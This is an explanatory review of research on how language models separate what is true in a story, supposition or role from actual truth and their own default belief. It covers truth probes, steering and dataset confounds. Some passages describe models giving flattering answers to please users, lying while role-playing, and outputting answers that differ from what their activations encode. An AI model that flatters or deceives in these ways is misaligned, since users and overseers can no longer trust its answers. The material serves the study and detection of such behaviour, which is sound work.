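# How language models represent what is true in a story, a supposition or another's beliefs, and what they take to be actually true

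## Truth in a context, actual truth and the model's own assessment

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. After reading "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red," a capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what colour the cup is. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, use this sentence to look for where in its computation the model keeps the two colours separate.

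To get both answers right, the model needs the two colours and something that links blue to Anna and red to the cup itself. It could store two judgements of the claim "the cup is blue", but one is enough if it changes with the context, so that the claim is judged true when the question is about Anna and false when it is about the cup. Both arrangements produce the same answers, so researchers can't tell from the answers alone which one a model has. This is why much of the research on this subject looks at the numbers inside the model.

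Suppose someone spends an hour working with a model on a novel in which the Moon landing was a hoax, and then asks in earnest when astronauts first landed on the Moon. If the model keeps only one judgment of whether the landing happened, and the novel last changed that judgment, the model may answer as though the novel were true.

### What "true" can be relative to

A frame is the context relative to which someone judges a statement, such as a story, a supposition, a document, a role, a character's beliefs, or the actual world. Linguists disagree about whether these belong together, and the word "frame" is neutral on that question. Formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, keeps them apart because they support different inferences. A counterfactual shifts attention to other possible worlds, and a past tense shifts the time. A belief report blocks the substitution of one name for another,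 so if Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, it does not follow that she believes Clark Kent can. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier treated them all as one operation, in which a phrase such as "in the painting" or "Anna believes" opens a partial "mental space" and the following words fill it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines which view fits a language model better.

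Truth in a frame is what holds according to the frame, whether or not it holds in the actual world. It can differ from what the text states. Holmes has a liver in the stories, though none of them mentions it, and a narrator can state things that are false in the story he is telling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fiction* (2019) discusses both cases. In the classic analysis, *Truth in fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis put a tacit prefix, "in such-and-such fiction", before statements such as "Holmes has a liver". The prefixed statement is true if the statement itself holds in the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and which otherwise differ least from ours, or from the world as the author's community believed it to be.

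On Lewis's analysis, reality fills in whatever a story leaves unstated, so a language model that handles fiction well has to use its knowledge of the real world to work out what is true in the story. The worry is that what is true in the story could also affect what the model takes to be actually true.

Actual truth is what holds in the real world, regardless of the text or the model's output. The cup is a slightly awkward example because there is no cup, and "in reality it is red" is one more claim in the text. Sentences like that can show whether a model keeps two stated values apart, but to test whether a story overrides something the model learned in training, researchers need claims whose truth can be checked outside the text.

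Default belief is the model's own assessment, measured by the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when nothing rewards another answer. The definition follows von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), who needed a baseline in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* for judging what models assert while playing conspiracy theorists or medieval physicians. They sampled five answers to each question from the plain assistant and discarded every question it got wrong, so default belief and actual truth always agree in their data. Under the definition itself, the two can differ. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that models output some falsehoods simply because they do not know better.

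The table shows how the three can differ. In its third row, an invented case, a novel dates a minor treaty to 1700, the archives date it to 1683, and the model has learned a wrong date, 1682, from its training text.

| Statement | Frame | True in the frame | Actually true | Default belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon invaded Russia | *War and Peace* | yes | yes | true |
| The 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set | the role of a conspiracy theorist | yes | no | false |
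| The treaty dates from 1682 | the novel | no | no | true |
| Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor | *The Lord of the Rings* | yes | nothing for it to be true of | depends on how one asks |

In the treaty row, a method that perfectly reads the model's own assessment would mark the statement as true, and a researcher who checks the result against the archives would count this as an error by the method. It therefore matters whether a study's labels come from an encyclopedia or from the model's own answers.

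*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses the Frodo sentence as an example of fictional truth. The sentence is true in its story, and no fact about the actual world contradicts it, because there was never a Frodo who stayed at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that "Othello was jealous" is not true as a claim about our world, since the name refers to nothing. The default assistant will presumably agree that Frodo carried the Ring if the question sounds like a literature quiz, and deny that any such person existed if it sounds like history. So finding an internal signal that marks the Frodo sentence as true tells us little about whether the signal follows the story or the world. The Moon landing sentence is far more informative, because its truth value in the story is the opposite of its truth value in the actual world.

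### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, according to *PatchLens* (2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The model predicts the next token using only the last token's vector in the final layer. After "New Orleans is in", the vector at "in" must therefore contain enough information about the three words before it to make "Louisiana" likely.

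An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The activations at one position, one per layer, form the residual stream, which is the model's running state for that token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama as having 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a prompt of twenty tokens produces 1,600 such vectors. Anyone who claims that a model represents something therefore has to specify the layer and token position.

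*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that only the last position has access to the whole input, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the cup example, the activations at the word "blue" can contain information about Anna's name and the verb "believes", but not about "red" or the final question, which come later. Whatever selects one of the two colours in reply to the question must therefore act at the question or after it.

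### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a separate classifier, usually a very simple one, that takes an activation as its only input and predicts some property of the text that produced it. The probe has no access to the prompt. A linear probe computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the property is truth, a positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false".

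To train the probe, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled statements through the model, stores each statement's *h* at a chosen layer and position, and uses a standard procedure such as logistic regression to find the *w* and *b* that best separate the two groups. The researcher then tests the probe on statements not used in the fitting. Marks and Tegmark also use a cruder method that works about as well in larger models. They subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and use the result as *w*. When the labels are true and false, *w* is a truth direction, and moving an activation along it raises the probe's score.

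Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied why a next-word predictor would contain such a direction by reproducing one in a single-layer toy model. In their training data, true statements tended to occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then, over a much longer stretch of training, learned to separate true from false because this improved its next-word predictions. If real models acquire the direction in a similar way, it helps them predict text by indicating what sort of text they are in. This does not settle how the direction would treat a false statement that is consistent with the novel it appears in.

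The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is what coin tosses would give, and 0 means that every false statement outscores every true one. Ying and colleagues report values from most of this range for probes on Llama-3.3-70B:

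- above 0.95 when a probe meets new statements of the kind that it was trained on;
- about 0.55 when probes for ordinary truth meet answers that the model had changed to please a user;
- about 0.28 for a probe that learned from cases where the user expects falsehoods, so that a true statement counts as the lie, and that then met ordinary statements.

When the value is as low as 0.28, the probe's scores still carry information about truth, but with the sign reversed (a flip).

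AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the constant *b* does not affect it, and it cannot detect a frame that shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose two true statements score 2 and 1, two false ones score −1 and −2, and putting all four into a story lowers every score by 3. The true statements then score −1 and −2, and the false ones −4 and −5. AUROC is still 1 because the order is unchanged, but the probe with its original threshold labels all four statements false. Whether such a story has "changed the model's representation of truth" therefore depends on whether one looks at AUROC or at accuracy with the original threshold.

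### Changing the activations

A good probe shows that a researcher can read a property from the activations, but the model may not use that property. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. There are three common ways to do this.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activation, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. Marks and Tegmark gave models false claims about the meaning of Spanish words and added a truth direction, scaled to move the probe's output from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one. They then tested whether the model continued "This statement is:" with TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false claims TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B (2023), the direction from the difference of averages reached 0.85,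 while the direction from logistic regression, fitted to the same statements about cities and their negations, reached 0.33. The two probes classified the Spanish claims about equally accurately, so their accuracies did not reveal the large difference in how much their directions affected the model's answers.

Ablation instead removes a direction. If *u* is a vector of length one, the activation *h* becomes *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*, which no longer varies along *u*. If the model relied on that direction for some answer, the answer should get worse.

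An interchange intervention copies part of the activations from one input into the processing of another. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the statement that Toronto is in Canada and stored all its activations. Then they ran it on the statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced a single activation with its Toronto counterpart, and recorded how far the model shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. They repeated this for every layer and position. In LLaMA-2-13B, the swap made a difference at the name of the city, at the end of the statement with its full stop, and at the last position, where the activations already encode the answer. The second of these is the natural place to look for a representation of whether the whole statement is true, and they trained their probes there. In the cup experiments, Steele and colleagues copy much less, only a few dimensions out of thousands, and test whether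 "blue" becomes "red".

All of these methods need controls. A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output, so Steele and colleagues, in their work on mental spaces, compare the effect of each steering vector with the effects of twenty random vectors of the same length.

### "The model believes"

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that offering a bet can test a person's beliefs but not a language model's, because the model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. They propose looking for an internal representation of truth and calling it belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent under negation, conjunction and paraphrase, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. Some sceptics hold that a system trained only to predict text cannot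 track truth. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track truth at least some of the time. They leave open the possibility that nothing in language models meets the four standards.

The model's default belief is *p* if the plain assistant keeps answering *p* when it has no reason to answer otherwise. Saying that "the model believes *p*" describes these answers and makes no claim about a mental state. One reason to measure default belief by answers is that if a probe's score defined what the model believes, no probe could be wrong about it.

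One of Herrmann and Levinstein's objections to relying on coherence alone is that the property "true at world *w*", where *w* can be any possible world, obeys the same logic as truth. In a consistent novel where the Moon landing was a hoax, "the landing was real" is false, its negation is true, and a conjunction is true only when both its parts are. A probe can therefore pass every test of logical coherence while detecting what is true in the novel rather than what is actually true.

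This leaves two questions. The first is whether a model's activations represent truth in a frame and actual truth separately, so that a researcher can read each of them when they disagree. The second is whether this separation keeps what the model has read or written inside a frame out of its sincere answers. Answering yes to the first doesn't settle the second, because a model could have a legible marker for "this comes from the novel" that plays no part in producing its answers. A model might also answer every sincere question correctly by going back to the text, or to what it learned in training, when asked, without maintaining a separate representation of actual truth that a probe could find.

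## Datasets that pull truth in a context apart from actual truth

A probe can separate "Krasnodar is in Russia" from "Krasnodar is in South Africa", and do equally well on a thousand other cities, but this doesn't show which kind of truth it detects. The sentences come without a story, so the frame is the actual world, and truth in the frame is the same as actual truth. If the model has learned the geography correctly, its default belief matches too, so all three labels are the same for every sentence.

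Some algebra makes the gap clear. Let *f* stand for truth in the frame and *r* for actual truth, each +1 for true and −1 for false. Suppose the activations contain both, and the probe's score is

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + \beta r + b$$

On plain statements *f* equals *r*, so training can fix only the sum of α and β. If that sum is 1.9, the probe may have α = 1.9 and β = 0, in which case its score inside a novel depends only on the novel. It may equally have α = 0 and β = 1.9, in which case the novel doesn't affect its score. The two probes give identical scores on the training data and on every other set of plain statements.

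Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) encountered this ambiguity in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They point out that a probe fitted to Alice's prompts could have found either the correct answer or "what the model will output", since the two are the same for those prompts.

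Training probes without labels doesn't solve this problem. Contrast-consistent search fits a probe without labels by requiring that the probabilities it assigns to a statement and to its negation add up to one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this requirement perfectly. They also added "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative" at random to a set of film reviews and fitted such probes to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review itself was positive. The prompt encouraged this by describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The activations still contained both pieces of information. They fell into two large groups by Alice's opinion,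 and each group split again by whether the review was positive. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, where most standard probes did no better than chance on the reviews. Normalising the activations differently raised the probes' average accuracy.

Farquhar and colleagues inserted the opinion at random, so it was independent of the right answer, and then scored the same probe against both. This let them tell which of the two the probe tracked. A dataset for stories likewise needs truth in the story to be independent of actual truth, and it needs a label for each.

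### Four possible encodings

Take again the novel in which the Moon landing was a hoax. A model that reads it could handle the claim "the 1969 landing took place on a film set" in at least four ways:

- It has one readout of truth, which follows the active frame. The claim scores as true inside the novel and as false outside it, and while the model is reading the novel no probe can recover the actual verdict.
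- It has one readout, which stays fixed to default belief. The claim scores as false everywhere, and the model relies on something else to keep its continuation of the novel consistent.
- It has two directions that a researcher can decode separately. One probe gives the novel's verdict and another the world's, and each still works on claims where the two verdicts conflict. A probe that learned from plain facts may read either direction or a blend of them.
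- It stores no verdict at all. It keeps the values, "film set" for the novel and "the Moon" from its training, and selects a frame when a question asks for one. A verdict should then appear only where something calls for it, and should change when the question changes from the novel to reality.

Testing whether a model has stored a verdict on a claim's truth requires changing the question while keeping the context fixed. *Mechanist* (2026) has templates that do this. Two versions begin with "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles" and continue with either "In reality, the final is held in" or "James thinks the final is held in". A third asks for the venue (New Jersey) with no context. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations over the sentence about James are identical in the first two versions. If a probe can read a verdict on Los Angeles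 from those activations, the model had stored one before the question appeared.

A model may also use different encodings at different depths. Mallen and colleagues found that probes fitted to Alice's prompts usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts in the middle layers of their models. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's wrong output instead. A result from a single layer therefore can't show which encoding the model has.

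### Two stories and two statements

The smallest dataset that can distinguish the encodings starts from one fact, such as where the landing took place, with a true value (the Moon) and a plausible false one (a film set). A researcher writes two novels that are as alike as possible, except that the landing is a hoax in one and happens as in history in the other. The model then reads each of two statements after each novel.

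| Statement | After the hoax novel | After the historical novel |
|---|---|---|
| "The 1969 landing took place on the Moon" | true in the world only | true in both |
| "The 1969 landing took place on a film set" | true in the story only | false in both |

Working out whether the statement is true in the story requires both the novel and the statement. Actual truth depends on the statement alone, so a probe for it can much more easily pick up something about the wording by mistake.

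The researcher does the same for several hundred facts and keeps whole facts back for testing, so that the probe can't succeed by remembering that sentences about landings on the Moon are true. The last step is to average the probe's scores in each of the four cells. Suppose they come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Actually true | Actually false |
|---|---|---|
| True in the story | +2.0 | +1.1 |
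| False in the story | −0.9 | −1.8 |

The frame effect is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row:

$$\frac{2.0 + 1.1}{2} - \frac{-0.9 - 1.8}{2} = 1.55 + 1.35 = 2.9$$

The world effect is the average of the left column minus the average of the right one:

$$\frac{2.0 - 0.9}{2} - \frac{1.1 - 1.8}{2} = 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.9$$

The interaction measures whether actual truth affects the score more in one row than in the other. It is (2.0 − 1.1) − (−0.9 + 1.8) = 0, so actual truth adds 0.9 to the score whether or not the statement is true in the story.

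In the earlier notation, this probe has α = 1.45, β = 0.45 and *b* = 0.1. The two weights add up to 1.9, so on plain factual statements it would be indistinguishable from a probe with the same total weight that tracks only actual truth or only truth in the story.

The frame effect is not zero, so this probe's readout is not fixed to default belief. It doesn't follow the frame alone either, because the world effect is also nonzero. The results are compatible with a single signal that mostly follows the story but includes some world knowledge, or with two separate directions if the probe picks up a mixture of them. They are also compatible with a model that stores no verdict, if it checks each statement against the story and its world knowledge when it processes the full stop.

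One can distinguish a single mixed signal from two directions by training a second probe on the same activations, with actual truth as the label. If there is only the mixed signal, the second probe can use only the four values in the table. It will correctly rank a statement true in both the story and the world above either kind of actually false statement, and a statement true only in the world above one false in both. But it will rank a statement true only in the world below one true only in the story. Three of the four comparisons are then correct, which gives an AUROC of 0.75 if one ignores the spread within each cell. With a separate direction for actual truth, the second probe's AUROC could get close to 1.

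This probe is wrong every time the story and the world conflict, though its AUROC of 0.75 could be mistaken for partial success at reading actual truth. Mallen and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare how probes transfer between Alice's and Bob's prompts, because they compute AUROC only on the examples where Alice and Bob disagree. On those examples, a value of 1 means that the probe always agrees with the truth, and 0 means that it always agrees with Bob. The invented probe would get 0 on the equivalent items, where the story and the world conflict.

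The interaction matters for a similar reason. A probe might detect only whether a statement is true in both the frame and the world, giving +2.0 to statements that are and −1.8 to all the rest. Its frame effect and world effect would both be 1.9, so it would look like an even blend of two kinds of truth. Only the interaction of 3.8 would show that the probe responds to the combination.

### Crossed datasets so far

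Mallen and colleagues built twelve datasets with two sets of labels each. In one, Alice says whether a city is the capital of its region and Bob says whether it is the region's largest city. In New York State, they disagree about Albany, the capital, and New York City, the largest city, but agree about Buffalo, which is neither. They also agree about Boston, which is both the capital and the largest city of Massachusetts. Real cities therefore provide all four combinations of the two labels, without anyone having to negate a sentence.

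Their best probing method, trained only on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When the training questions were also easier than the test questions, the best method recovered 75%. This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer in a form a probe can read while it outputs a different one. It is weaker evidence about stories, because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) taught the models to make Bob's errors when a keyword appeared, and none of the models had more than 12 billion parameters.

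The capitals data also show that researchers need to check whether a model adopted the frame at all, because the models barely learned Bob's rule. On hard questions, even a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts agreed with the truth at an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.93 for a probe trained to be correct in Alice's prompts. With so small a difference, the share of it that a probe recovers is meaningless, and for plain logistic regression that share came out at −0.93. In a dataset of stories, researchers can check by asking the model what happens in each story and dropping the items it gets wrong.

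More recently, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) covered all four combinations of whether a claim is true today and whether a historical figure would have accepted it, though its main comparison uses only the false claims. Other recent datasets, such as the Frodo statements of Ying and colleagues, include fiction but don't cross it with another variable. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) collects statements about fictional cities, medicines and words, including some words from Dothraki and Na'vi. It excludes any name that also exists in reality and classes all the statements as neither true nor false.

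Statements about fictional characters belong in a third category, separate from "actually true" and "actually false". They are useful because if a model represents "Frodo carried the Ring" and "Gimli carried the Ring" differently, the difference can't come from what is true of any real person. It may still come from familiarity. *Epistemic Familiarity* separates its fictional statements from newly invented ones because models have probably read about many of the fictional places and things during training.

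### What else differs between the cells

Statements that differ in truth usually differ in other respects as well, and a probe may read one of those instead.

Likelihood is the most obvious confound, because language models are trained to predict text. True sentences tend to be more probable than false ones. In the role-play data of von Klinski and colleagues, the factual answer was more probable than the false one in 83.1% of pairs on average. But after a long novel about a hoax, a sentence that fits the novel will often be more probable than one that doesn't. An effect of likelihood can therefore be mistaken for an effect of actual truth in one dataset and of truth in the context in another. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence. To separate likelihood from truth, a dataset can include true sentences that hardly anyone would write, such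 as "the landing did not take place in a swimming pool". It can also make false answers the expected ones, as von Klinski and colleagues do with a game that awards points for them.

If a prompt tells the model to stay in character, every statement that is true in the story also follows the instruction, so an apparent frame effect may come from instruction-following. The simplest remedy is to give the story without any instruction. If the study needs one, some true and some false statements in each cell of the design should violate it. Ying and colleagues do something similar by asking the model to pretend to be dishonest, which makes true statements violate the instruction.

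If writers make statements false by inserting "not", negation becomes a cue for falsehood. This happens in practice. For a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, Mallen and colleagues took Bob's rule from shortcuts that earlier researchers had found in the human annotations, and the rule looks only for words such as "not", "nobody" and "never". Half of the statements in every cell should therefore contain a negation, in varied wording. Adding "not" reverses both truth in the story and actual truth, so if "the landing took place on the Moon" is true only in the world, "the landing did not take place on the Moon" belongs in the cell for statements true only in the story.

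Topic is easy to control for if every fact appears in all four cells. It is a serious problem in datasets that take their fictional truths from fantasy novels and their actual truths from an atlas, because a probe can do well by detecting the topic instead of truth.

Word overlap is harder to remove. The hoax novel will mention a film set and the historical one may not, so "film set" could score highly after the hoax novel simply because the phrase appeared there. To prevent this, both novels should mention both places. Newspapers in the hoax novel can report a landing on the Moon, and a character in the historical novel can spread the rumour about the film set.

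*Legible Failures* (2026) uses a stricter control for a related task, in which a text assigns an obligation to each of several entities. It keeps the text fixed and asks about each entity in turn. With *K* entities, a probe that only detects which obligations occur in the text, or which came last, gives the same answer every time and is right in one case out of *K*. A probe that detects which entity has which obligation changes its answer with the question. On trials where the model itself had answered wrongly, the probes beat the 1/*K* baseline in 15 of 16 models, with accuracies from 0.11 to 0.98 across all 16. The correct pairing was therefore present in the model's activations but did not determine its answer.

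A system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation, can reveal whether an answer is labelled true or false. If all the false answers come from a model with the prompt "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" and all the true ones from the plain assistant, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also test true and false answers under the same persona prompt. The design with two novels avoids this problem because each novel precedes both a statement that is true in it and one that is false in it.

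Even neutral wording affects some methods. Mallen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with a single question template and then with a mixture of ten or more. Contrast-consistent search recovered 67% of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth with the single template, but none of it with the mixture. Logistic regression rose from 63% to 70%.

### Claims that the model gets wrong

If the researcher used only facts that the model knows, the invented world effect of 0.9 could be due to either actual truth or the model's default belief. The two would then coincide on every item, just as truth in the frame and actual truth coincide on plain statements.

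A false claim that the model takes to be true can separate default belief from actual truth. If the smaller effect in the example comes from default belief, such a claim should average +2.0 after a story in which it holds and −0.9 after one in which it doesn't. If the effect comes from actual truth, the averages should be +1.1 and −1.8. The activations can contain the actual truth about something the model gets wrong if the model learned enough to work out the right answer but doesn't use it when it replies.

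Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected answers of this sort from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Asked to name a politician born in New York City, a model might offer Hillary Clinton, although it gives a different birthplace for her in a separate conversation. Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers to ordinary quiz questions, then applied them to these cases. The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract its answer. Pushing the activations at the end of an answer towards "false" made the models retract it over 70% of the time, and pushing them towards "true" reduced retractions to almost none. The probes' readings were therefore closer to the model's judgement at that moment than to factual correctness. The items still don't test default belief cleanly,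 because default belief requires a consistent answer and the model's answer depends on how one asks.

A more controlled way to get such items is to train the error into the model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treat a false claim as fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 claims, some quite plausible, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league, and some contrary to basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The models used most of the plausible claims in their tasks and held on to them even when told that they had just learned something false. Under linear probes, the activations for these claims often resembled those for true statements. When the false claim was in a system prompt instead, the model used it in its tasks but often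 gave it up when challenged, and its activations remained distinct from those for true statements. The same false claim can thus be the content of a frame when it is prompted and something close to a default belief when it is trained in.

Labeling the model's default belief requires a measurement outside the frame. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer in a fresh conversation, with the original question but without the role or instruction that produced the answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. The answer may still contain traces of the role, for instance in its wording. For their data on flattery, Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer, given before it sees the user's opinion, as its true belief.

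*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) keeps questions that the model gets wrong, which von Klinski and colleagues discard. Three of its four main test sets contain 100 items on which the model's belief differs from the truth and 50 closely related items on which the two agree. The paper measures only the model's answers and includes no stories.

None of these datasets varies truth in a frame, actual truth and default belief independently. That would take eight combinations, which existing work nearly provides. One of the claims Slocum and colleagues implanted by fine-tuning is that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Two stories and two statements, one of each for each temperature, give four combinations in the original model, where belief agrees with the truth. The same texts give the other four in the fine-tuned model, where belief disagrees with the truth.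 Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues fit a new probe to each model they fine-tune. The implanted claim would also have to be plausible, since Slocum and colleagues found that the activations for claims that contradict basic knowledge still differ from those for things the model learned in the ordinary way.

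## Whether one truth direction serves facts, negations and fiction

The simplest encoding would be a single direction along which every true statement, whatever its subject or wording, scores higher than every false one. Early results made this look plausible. Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023) and used it to separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark then showed that their mass-mean direction, a difference of averages, carried over to new topics and sentence structures.

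Negation was the first serious problem for truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. Bürger and colleagues replied in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) that models do represent truth for both kinds of sentence, but that a probe fitted only to affirmative sentences mixes truth with polarity, which is whether a sentence affirms or denies something. They described one dimension that separates true from false regardless of polarity, and another that does so for affirmative sentences but reverses for negated ones.

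### How a negation reverses a probe

Suppose activations had only these two dimensions. True statements get +1 on the first coordinate and false ones −1. On the second, true affirmative statements get +2 and false ones −2, and for negated statements the signs are the other way round. A researcher now fits a probe to affirmative sentences only. The average true activation minus the average false one is (2, 4), which points the same way as *w* = (1, 2), and this gives the following scores:

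| Statement | Actually true | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | no | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe correctly classifies every sentence of the kind it was trained on and misclassifies every negated one, so its AUROC on negated sentences is 0. If the coordinates have strengths *g* and *q* instead of 1 and 2, a true negated statement scores *g*² − *q*², so the probe ranks negated statements backwards whenever the second coordinate is stronger. Training on all four sentences averages out the second coordinate, so the probe points along (1, 0) and classifies all four correctly.

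The second coordinate is +2 whenever Paris appears with France and −2 whenever Paris appears with Australia, with or without "not", so it may reflect only whether the two names belong together.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed this reversal through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe fitted to affirmative sentences about cities is nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4. Its AUROC on negated sentences is about 0 between layers 4 and 10, but it classifies them well in the middle layers. At layer 7, the dimension that depends on polarity explains about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the dimension that ignores polarity explains about 0.1, close to the four-to-one ratio in the invented example. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explains about 0.33, and by layer 16 the dimension that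 ignores polarity explains more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's processing and isn't a general property of truth directions.

From the middle layers on, one direction can serve both facts and their negations, at least when the model only has to recall a fact or two. This fails when the model has to count. A probe fitted to claims about lists of two cities, such as "exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", gets an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe fitted to the five-city claims reaches 0.82, so the activations contain the answer, but along a different direction. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", a usable direction appears only in later layers. One direction therefore doesn't completely cover even statements about actual truth. The experiments probed only the last token in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters,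 and larger models may do better.

### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues added fiction to the comparison. They assembled five sets of statements: true or false by definition ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical ("humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes"), logical ("99 < 100"), fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the first four sets, with about 1,200 statements each, half of them true. The ethical set contains 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset, each followed by the verdict "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

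All the other statements appeared as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact". The probes used the average activation over the reply at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Ying and colleagues repeated their main experiments on smaller Llama and Qwen models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and on versions of these models that had not gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

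A probe trained on one of the five kinds of statement also separated true from false in the other four. A probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims, and transfer was also high between fiction and the definitional, empirical and logical sets. So a probe trained only on statements about chromosomes and planets ranks "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers" above "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark".

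Some of this transfer could come from how Gemini made the false statements. It wrote the true claims first and then falsified them, sometimes by adding "not", so "not" is more common in the false statements in all four sets. A probe could learn this cue from one set and use it in the others. The cue can't explain all of the transfer, because the probes also transferred to the ethical set, where "not" doesn't mark a false verdict, and to several benchmarks where the model itself had written the honest and dishonest answers.

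The probes for ordinary truth did fail on two other sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One contains the answers changed to please a user. The other, the "expectation-inverted" set, includes the request to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as lies. A result so close to chance is odd for the second set, because a probe that tracked actual truth despite the pretence would disagree with every label and score near 0, and one whose output reversed to match the pretence would score near 1.

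A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set usually scores false ordinary statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0.28. Reversing the sign of its scores would raise the AUROC only to about 0.72, so the pretence does more than reverse the usual truth direction. The probe's direction overlaps only partly with the one for plain facts.

Post-training also moves these directions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected flattering answers with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

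### What a probe trained on everything has found

When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets together, it did about as well on each one as the best probe trained on a single set. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training a probe on one kind of statement fails to find it.

This direction can't represent actual truth, because "true" statements are labelled honest in one set and dishonest in another, and the joint probe learned to reproduce both labellings. It might represent something like whether an answer is honest in its context, or it might represent no single property. Suppose true and false facts differ only along one axis, while flattering and sincere answers differ only along another. A probe with weight on both axes would separate both sets without finding anything they share, and a space of 8,192 dimensions has plenty of room for such combinations.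 Ying and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that a detector trained on very varied data may still miss a new kind of deception. Testing a joint probe on a kind of statement left out of its training would help show whether it had found a shared signal or combined separate ones.

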